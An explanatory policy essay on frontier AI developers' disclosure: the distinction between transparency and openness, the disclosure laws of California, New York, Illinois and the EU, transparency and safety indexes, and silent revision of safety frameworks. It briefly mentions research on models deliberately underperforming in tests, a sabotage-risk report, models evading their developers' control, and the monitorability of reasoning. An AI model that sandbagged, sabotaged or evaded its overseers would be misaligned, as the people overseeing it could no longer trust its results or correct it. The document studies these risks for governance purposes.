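# Transparency and openness by frontier AI developers: what current frameworks achieve and what a fuller regime would need

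## What transparency and openness mean for frontier AI developers

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and they know far more about those systems than governments, outside scientists or the public do. The best known include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Transparency means making information about a developer's models and practices available to people outside the company. Openness means letting outsiders use, inspect or build on the model itself, its training code or its training data. People often use the two words interchangeably, which confuses much of the debate over what these companies owe the public.

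*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so the threshold moves as the technology improves. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends the capabilities of an existing one, not one that only builds a product on someone else's model. The paper uses capability as the measure because it tracks risk more directly than spending or computing power does. Most laws instead define these companies by revenue and training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), presumably because a company can know those figures before any testing.

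### What a company learns while it builds a model

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the making of a general-purpose system into six stages, which overlap in practice. It begins with data. Staff and contractors collect, filter and standardise an immense number of examples, many of them from the internet, and so the company knows what it took, what it bought and what it threw away. Outsiders mostly don't. When Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on what they disclose, only IBM named its sources of licensed data. (Those scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, several generations ago.)

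Pre-training comes next. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model for weeks or months and adjust its weights, the numbers that store what it learns. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. By the end of pre-training, the developer knows how much computation the run took and what it cost. IBM put the total cost for one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and Writer, which sells to businesses, gave a figure of $7–8 million. The other 11 companies published no figure. Wan and colleagues also noticed that developers were most secretive about compute for the models that had used the most of it, according to outside estimates.

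In post-training, the developer refines this raw model with smaller datasets and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until it is satisfied with the results. Company staff therefore see the versions that failed and the behaviour that further training removed, while the public sees test scores. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model's high score on questions it was trained on is weak evidence of its ability.

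The developer then joins the model to other parts, such as an interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. The company can tell whether the model declined a request or a filter stopped it, but an outsider who tests the system can't always do so.

The system then goes into use. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" for putting a system to work, either inside the company or for customers, and "release" for making the model accessible to others, as a download or through an online interface. A company can therefore deploy a model without releasing it. The last stage is monitoring, in which the developer watches for failures and misuse once customers are using the system, and updates it. Wan and colleagues found no company that gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship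 model.

### Telling the terms apart

Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least a model's weights. The distinction is right, but "public" is too narrow for transparency. Some information goes only to a regulator or an auditor, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, accept that such a carefully chosen audience is sometimes appropriate. It makes more sense to count any disclosure outside the company as transparency and then ask who receives it. Bommasani and colleagues also want disclosed information to be available, shareable, legible and verifiable. A long table of benchmark scores can easily be available and shareable without being legible or verifiable.

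Openness comes in degrees because a company can release some parts of a model and withhold others. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and treats the system around it separately. The paper came out of a February 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, companies and civil society groups, held by Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Because a model has several parts, the older idea of open-source software transfers badly. An ordinary program has source code that a programmer can read and change, but it is unclear whether a model's "source" is its training data, its weights or both.

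Earlier writers measured openness in several ways. Irene Solaiman's 2023 scale has six levels: fully closed, staged access, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Others award points. The Open Source Initiative, a body that defines what counts as open source, sets a single standard that a system either meets or fails. A scale is convenient, but it hides how the parts vary independently, since a developer may publish its weights and withhold its data. Some benefits also need several parts at once. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, a summary of the same meeting, gives the example of reproducing research, which may require code, data and weights together. That summary also lists the Stanford transparency index, the forerunner of the one by Wan and colleagues, among the ways to score openness, which shows how easily even specialists confuse openness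 with transparency.

"Open weights" names one level on such a scale. Outsiders who have the weights can run the model, alter it and study its internals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasizes the independent scrutiny this permits, but acknowledges that nobody can reproduce the training without the data and code. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pre-training from one release to the next, also distinguishes open weights from open-source AI. Even if a developer published everything, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out, readers would have to trust that the published weights came from the published code and data. They could inspect the code, search the data for test questions and retrain part of the model to see whether the results roughly match, but this would be only a partial check, and an expensive one for a large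 model.

"Transparency" is also often used for two other ideas. One is interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's inner workings. A developer could be entirely candid about a model even if no one, including the developer, understood how it worked. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the heading "Model Transparency" for its research on whether models deliberately underperform in tests, which is unrelated to what companies publish.

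The other is assurance, in which someone who has seen the evidence gives a judgement that people who haven't seen it can rely on. With company accounts, for example, investors read the auditor's opinion rather than the ledgers. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency is not enough on its own, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They are probably right, but the public then needs grounds for trusting the auditor.

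### Four questions and three cases

Any disclosure scheme is easier to judge if we ask what it reveals, to whom, how soon, and who checks it. Bommasani and colleagues name the first two as the core issues for policymakers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises timing in its 2026 proposal, the *ai 2040 transparency plan*, by asking who gets to know about experiments and training runs "and with what latency". The question of who checks follows from the word "verifiable".

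Who a developer informs, and when, can depend on the type of information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments. Information on risks, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers report in turn. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer could tell auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else a little later.

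Three kinds of model put the definitions under some strain.

| | What comes out | Who sees it | How soon | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights, no account of training | The model itself | Everyone | At release | Anyone can test its behaviour; its origins rest on trust |
| Closed model with a detailed risk report | The company's argument, test results and safeguards | The public, sometimes with cuts | At release or at intervals | The company, and any outsider it admits |
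| Powerful model used only inside its company | Whatever the company volunteers or a law demands | Often a regulator at most | Possibly long after use began | Usually nobody outside |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba come close to the first row. All three let anyone download their flagship models, but they averaged only 30 points out of 100 from Wan and colleagues, against 81 for AI21 Labs and IBM, which also released weights. All three disclosed something. DeepSeek, for instance, disclosed the hardware and duration of its final training run. But Alibaba scored zero on both risks and safeguards, so an outsider could measure what its Qwen 3 model did without learning which dangers the company had considered before releasing it. Writer did not release its weights but scored 72. Openness and transparency are correlated across the whole group, but a developer can have either without much of the other.

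Anthropic's Claude 4 belongs in the second row. It earned 60% of the available points on risks and 80% on safeguards, but none on compute or on the properties of its training data. Outsiders could follow the company's reasoning about danger in some detail but knew almost nothing about what had gone into the model. They also had to trust much of the evidence without being able to check it, since public documents seldom show whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, as Brundage and colleagues note. A developer can partly address this problem by giving an outside organisation more access. For a later report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared existing internal materials with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and answered its questions, though the public still read only a report.

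The third row is the hardest. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", before any release. Openness can't help at this stage because nothing has been released for outsiders to examine, and transparency that starts with a product's launch doesn't cover this period. Anthropic did publish test results before releasing the model, including a marked jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it did so voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues also drop the usual requirement that an "internal" model be exclusive to its maker. They count any model that does privileged work within the company, such as AI research or generating training data, because a model already on sale may be helping to build its successor.

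### What disclosure is for

Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an instrumental goal, so whether there is enough of it depends on what it is meant to achieve. Transparency has many uses, from settling copyright disputes to helping customers choose. For severe risks, four purposes matter most, and a regime is sufficient if it serves all four.

Regulators need information early enough to act on it. In the usual case Kolt and colleagues describe, a developer reports that a model has new biological or cyber capabilities, and national security experts respond by proposing further tests or new rules. Such reports lose value quickly, and even an accurate one may be useless if it arrives after the model has been in use for six months.

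Outside experts must be able to dispute a safety argument. For this purpose, detailed disclosure matters more than fast disclosure, because critics need the assumptions and raw results as well as the conclusion. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* argues that when only a company's employees have seen the latest evidence, officials have nobody else to consult, and those employees have a massive conflict of interest.

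Cheating must be likely to be detected. According to the plan, a developer hiding a forbidden training run would find it easier to outwit a few overstretched auditors than to foresee every analysis the public might run on published logs. This is plausible but not yet established, and it assumes the logs are complete, which publication can't guarantee.

Finally, rivals must be able to trust one another's restraint. The plan focuses mainly on the United States and China, since neither would slow down on the other's word, but the same logic applies to companies. Many researchers value that current models do much of their reasoning in readable text, which lets people monitor it. But each company has a reason to explore designs that would lose this property, in case a competitor develops one first. If companies could see that nobody was seriously pursuing such designs, they could more easily avoid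 them.

These purposes call for different measures. A prompt, confidential message to a regulator serves the first but doesn't help the outside expert, and two governments could conceivably verify a pause by monitoring each other's chips without showing anyone a safety argument. Total research transparency, the plan's preferred scheme, aims to serve all four purposes by having nearly all frontier research published at once. Every such scheme also has drawbacks, and Bommasani and colleagues single out those for security and competition.

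At first, disclosure by frontier AI developers was voluntary. In 2023 leading companies made commitments to the Biden administration, and the G7 drew up a code of conduct; both called for public reports on models. In May 2024 companies at a summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which added a promise to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. That September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that, among other things, would have opened developers' safety practices to outside scrutiny. He then asked a group of scholars for advice. Their report, published in June 2025 (Bommasani et al.), recommended a "trust but verify" approach with public disclosure as a central part. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage severe risks. By the end of that year California,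 New York and the European Union had all adopted disclosure rules for frontier developers.

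## What the laws require developers to publish

The European Union's duties began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's law and a newer one in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws share most of their wording. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's rules have a different legal basis and cover more companies, but companies write much the same documents to comply with them.

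Other schemes follow a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine: six state bills (some of which failed or are still pending), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the 2024 Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic published in 2025. Under all nine, the developer writes a safety framework, assesses and reduces its models' risks, and publishes the framework, sometimes with redactions. The schemes differ much more in which companies and dangers they cover.

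### Which companies and which dangers

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the serious duties apply to these large developers. New York and Illinois adopted both thresholds.

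Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells almost nothing could train a model as capable as any on the market, and it would have to publish only a short factual notice when releasing it. It wouldn't be fined for omitting the notice, because in all three states the fines for missing documents apply only to large developers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

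The three state laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define almost identically as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm that builds up gradually falls outside the definition, so a company can comply fully without publishing anything about, say, its chatbot's effect on users' mental health.

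The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models, and that the risks the Act covers include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In their statement, included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and they urge the European Commission to update it or to also consider measures of capability.

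| | Training compute | Revenue test for the main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
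| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | None | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's AI Office can enforce the EU's rules from 2026 for new models but only from 2027 for those already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### Two public documents

SB 53 creates two public documents, a framework for the company as a whole and a transparency report for each release.

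In the framework, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten matters. They include the standards the company follows, the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors. They also include the review before a release or extensive internal use, the internal rules that make staff follow the framework, and the criteria for updating it. The remaining three are the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The company must publish the framework on its website, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

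A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its web address, a means of contact, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Most of this would be in any launch announcement. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It may put all this in a system card, which many companies already release with a model.

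Under the statute, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use, copy or alter it, or build it into other software. A limited release to chosen customers would count. Use by the company's own staff doesn't, and neither does giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official approves the redactions beforehand, and SB 53 does not specify who may later read the unredacted version. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use,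 and frontier developers of any size report critical safety incidents to the same office. These summaries and reports are exempt from public-records requests.

New York has adopted nearly the same rules as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled closely on California's law.

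California's framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas New York's "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A company that published two vague sentences on its thresholds would have a harder time defending them in New York. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, and the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements. That makes New York's regime the easiest of the three to strengthen without a new statute. Large developers must also file a statement naming their major owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

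Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a yearly independent audit as its most significant difference from the other two laws. Illinois also requires the ownership filing, renewed annually. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which could help anyone comparing dozens of releases.

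In Illinois, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in 2028, but the passage on transparency reports has no such date, so it seems to apply from January 2027. For that first year, large developers would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. They can presumably use the one they wrote for California.

### Europe's fuller file for the regulator

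The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that signs the Code gets what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume that following the Code amounts to complying with the Act. A company may also decline to sign and prove its compliance another way.

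A signatory's framework must contain some things that no American state requires. The company must set out tiers of risk, outline the safeguards for each tier, and state and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, and by what process. Finally, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and give its assumptions and uncertainties. If companies published these forecasts in full, outsiders would have some warning of dangerous capabilities before they arrived.

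Developers mostly don't have to publish their safety frameworks or model reports in the EU. They send both to the AI Office, with each model's report due before the model enters the European market. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code of Practice, they publish summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

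The Code's transparency chapter works similarly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies fill in a standard form on each model's datasets, computing power, energy use and other technical details. They keep it for at least ten years and supply it on request to the AI Office and to businesses that build on the model. Most companies in the Stanford transparency index did not disclose the compute and data information that the form covers. The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content. Otherwise, European rules give the regulator more information than the American states' laws do, and give the public less.

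### One model under four regimes

A hypothetical company had revenue of $2 billion in 2026. It operates in all three states, sells in Europe and has signed the Code. On 1 February 2027, it starts training a model whose training will use more than 10^26 operations. Its engineers start using the finished model on 1 May, and customers get access on 1 September.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
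|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: training starts | Public: framework | Public: framework. To the state: ownership statement | To the state: ownership statement | To the Commission: notice by 15 February; framework final by 15 March |
| 1 May to 31 August: internal use | Public: nothing on this model. To the state: summary of any internal-use assessment | As in California | As in California | Public: nothing on this model. The company keeps running lighter tests |
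| 1 September: release | Public: transparency report with risk summaries | As in California | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | Public: training-data summary and, where necessary, short versions of the framework and model report. To the AI Office: full model report |
| Afterwards | Public: any material change to the framework, within 30 days | As in California | Public: framework from 1 January 2028, later an audit report | To the AI Office: updates |

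The European dates in the first row follow from two deadlines. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. It must finalize its framework within four weeks after that, and no later than two weeks before release.

For the first seven months, the public can read how the company handles risk in general, but no law requires the company to disclose to the public that this model exists. The states receive confidential summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the company choose the alternative schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to it. If the company gave the model to a few favoured customers in July, its transparency report would be due that month.

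If a company with $2 billion in annual revenue published no transparency report, California could fine it at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.05% of that revenue. The European maximum, 3% of turnover, would be about $60 million. The company could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, so bad publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general is probably the stronger deterrent.

### What the developer decides

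The state laws require a company to have thresholds but don't set them. One developer might treat a model as dangerous when it gives a biology graduate noticeable help with a weapon, another only when it can guide a novice through every step, and both could comply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

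Companies also have discretion over testing. A transparency report summarises the assessments that the company's own framework calls for, so if the framework calls for few, the report will contain little. The company also decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, though it must describe how it decides. In California and New York, it does not have to use outside assessors, but it must disclose the extent of their involvement. If the company finds that a model's risk is high, the three state laws do not forbid it from releasing the model unless its own framework does.

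The European Code leaves somewhat less to the company's discretion. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to the state of the art and justify their criteria to the AI Office. They must also base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Signatories still write the criteria themselves. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but the Code contains no fixed number or test to settle the dispute.

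A single limit for all companies would be easier to enforce and would let outsiders compare companies directly. But legislators would have had to choose it while specialists disagree about how to measure the dangers. Because statutes change slowly, a bad limit could also stay in law after the evidence no longer supported it.

### How far industry shaped the rules

Much of this began as company practice. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported enough or reported consistently. In July 2025, while California's legislators were still revising the bill, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law that would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and made it illegal to lie about following the framework.

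The enacted laws go further than Anthropic's proposal by requiring incident reports and confidential summaries on internal use, and Illinois adds an audit. They also cover the security of unreleased weights, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's text. But they apply more narrowly than Anthropic's proposal, which set the cut-off at around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The spending test would have covered well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell.

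California's bill also had a $100 million revenue threshold until late in its passage. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators met opponents' concerns by raising the threshold to $500 million, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and making assessments of internal use confidential instead of requiring large developers to publish them. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

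CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those closest to industry practice became law. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the resulting laws a de facto national standard because frontier developers operate in all three states. Staying close to industry practice made agreement possible, but it also meant that the most conscientious companies had to change rather little. The laws matter more for a company that would otherwise publish nothing, or that might abandon its framework if a competitor pulled ahead.

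### "Trust but verify" and the charge of self-regulation

Bommasani and colleagues gave this approach its slogan, "trust but verify", in their report for Governor Newsom. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, explains the reasoning more fully. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act only after serious harm has occurred. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Some of the study's writers also worked on the Newsom report, so they are defending an approach they helped to create.

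SB 53 currently relies more on trust than on verification. California's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a required document, violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it does not provide for routine inspections, and a summary can be misleading in ways people would notice only if they saw the underlying tests. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

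The state laws can be criticized as self-regulation with official approval. A company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges its own results, and it has an incentive to set the threshold where its next product will pass. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) stresses the need to make AI laboratories decide in the public interest.

The criticism is largely right about who sets the standard, but SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break the promises in its framework. Suppose a framework commits the company to an outside test for bioweapons risk before every release, and managers skip the test to meet a launch date. Before SB 53, the likely consequence was embarrassment, if anyone found out. Now the company has broken the law, and it must either disclose in its transparency report that no outsider took part or risk making a false statement,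 which is a separate violation.

Because precise promises are easier to enforce, a cautious legal department will prefer vague ones. Under the statute, a company can also lower its standards as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could apparently relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish the new framework a few weeks later, so critics would see the change only after customers had the model.

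The other defence is that disclosure produces evidence for better rules. When every large developer must describe its thresholds and results, legislators can see which practices are common, which companies lag behind and where a binding minimum would be feasible. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and expect later policies to build on it. How much legislators can learn depends partly on details California has yet to settle, such as how specific a framework must be. Companies that define danger differently will produce results that are hard to compare, and redactions will remove some of the most useful ones. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and by the same date the Department of Technology must give the legislature its first advice on which companies the law should cover.

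## What the published documents reveal and leave out

Developers write these documents and largely decide what goes into them, so two companies can comply with the same law yet tell the public very different amounts. Several groups have tried to measure the difference. The broadest attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that began in 2023 and covers topics ranging from water use to whistleblower policies. Other studies look more closely at safety frameworks and how companies revise them.

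### How the transparency index works

Wan and colleagues ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Thirty-four concern what went into building it, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. A company earns one point for each answer that meets a written standard. All points count equally, so publishing how much water training used counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests.

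For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, so some of the gaps were evidently easy to fill. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could publish new information there, so comparisons between the two groups are not very reliable.

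The final average was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned about a quarter of the points on computing power and on how much people use their models, and 69% on release practices and acceptable-use policies. Their openness about severe risks fell in between. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of risk tests when they released their models, and only the last three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

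### Why the average fell

The average in 2024 was 17 points higher, at 58, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the set of companies and most of the questions changed. Nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the rest from older ones, making several stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

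Four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, were also new to the list and averaged just over 20. The nine companies that appeared in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, roughly 6 points less than the year before, so about two-thirds of the overall fall came from the change in companies. The 6-point drop reflects both real changes in behaviour and the effect of new questions. Some companies' scores changed much more than this average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

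The firmest evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped answering questions they used to answer. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data, even though it was among the top scorers. Meta had disclosed the number of chips it used, but for its newer model it gave only their type and the total hours of use. Several important developers did become less transparent, but the headline figure exaggerates how much. It also can't measure whether the new laws work, because Wan and colleagues collected most of their information before those laws applied.

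### What a high score leaves open

IBM answered the question about risk tests with scores for explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. A bank choosing a chatbot might find these useful. But IBM gave no separate figure for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control, the dangers that SB 53 addresses. A small model that cost about $10 million probably couldn't do much in those areas, so the omission may be reasonable. Even so, the omission means readers can learn almost nothing from a score of 95 about how the company would handle a dangerous model.

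*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting AI test results in one place, uses the term "safetywashing" for the danger that a developer may treat complete documentation as evidence of rigorous testing. A point in a transparency index also does not establish that the developer's statement is true. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written statement can later be used against them. This offers some protection, but only if someone eventually learns the facts.

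The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge companies' safety practices as well as their openness. For the July edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, with a cutoff of 3 June. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and none scored above C+ overall.

| | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026: overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
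|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 14 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | F | F | D- |

DeepSeek and OpenAI are only three points apart in the first column, but DeepSeek fails on safety and has not published a framework. It earned many of its points by describing how it built its model.

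The grades have problems too. The experts chose how much weight to give each heading. The "information sharing" grade partly reflects whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Such an endorsement has little to do with sharing information. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful.

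### What the frameworks commit companies to

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn partly from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

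This is a demanding standard, because those industries have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Other AI companies have therefore already promised much of what a typical framework lacks.

The frameworks are particularly weak on thresholds, with every company scoring below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Readers can't predict from this language what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal planning tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

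That study came out just before SB 53 took effect. Five months after the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks but that numerical thresholds were still rare. OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

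The reviewers also found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that xAI had no data on whether its model could do AI research. SB 53 permits these gaps because it lets each company choose its own tests.

### How companies change their promises

A framework is a poor guide to a company's conduct if the company can quietly rewrite it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 framework versions and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, threshold or consequences, then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

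Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if any mention of the type of commitment that changed is counted as identifying the change. Of the existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that loosened a rule, compared with 52% of those that made a rule stricter.

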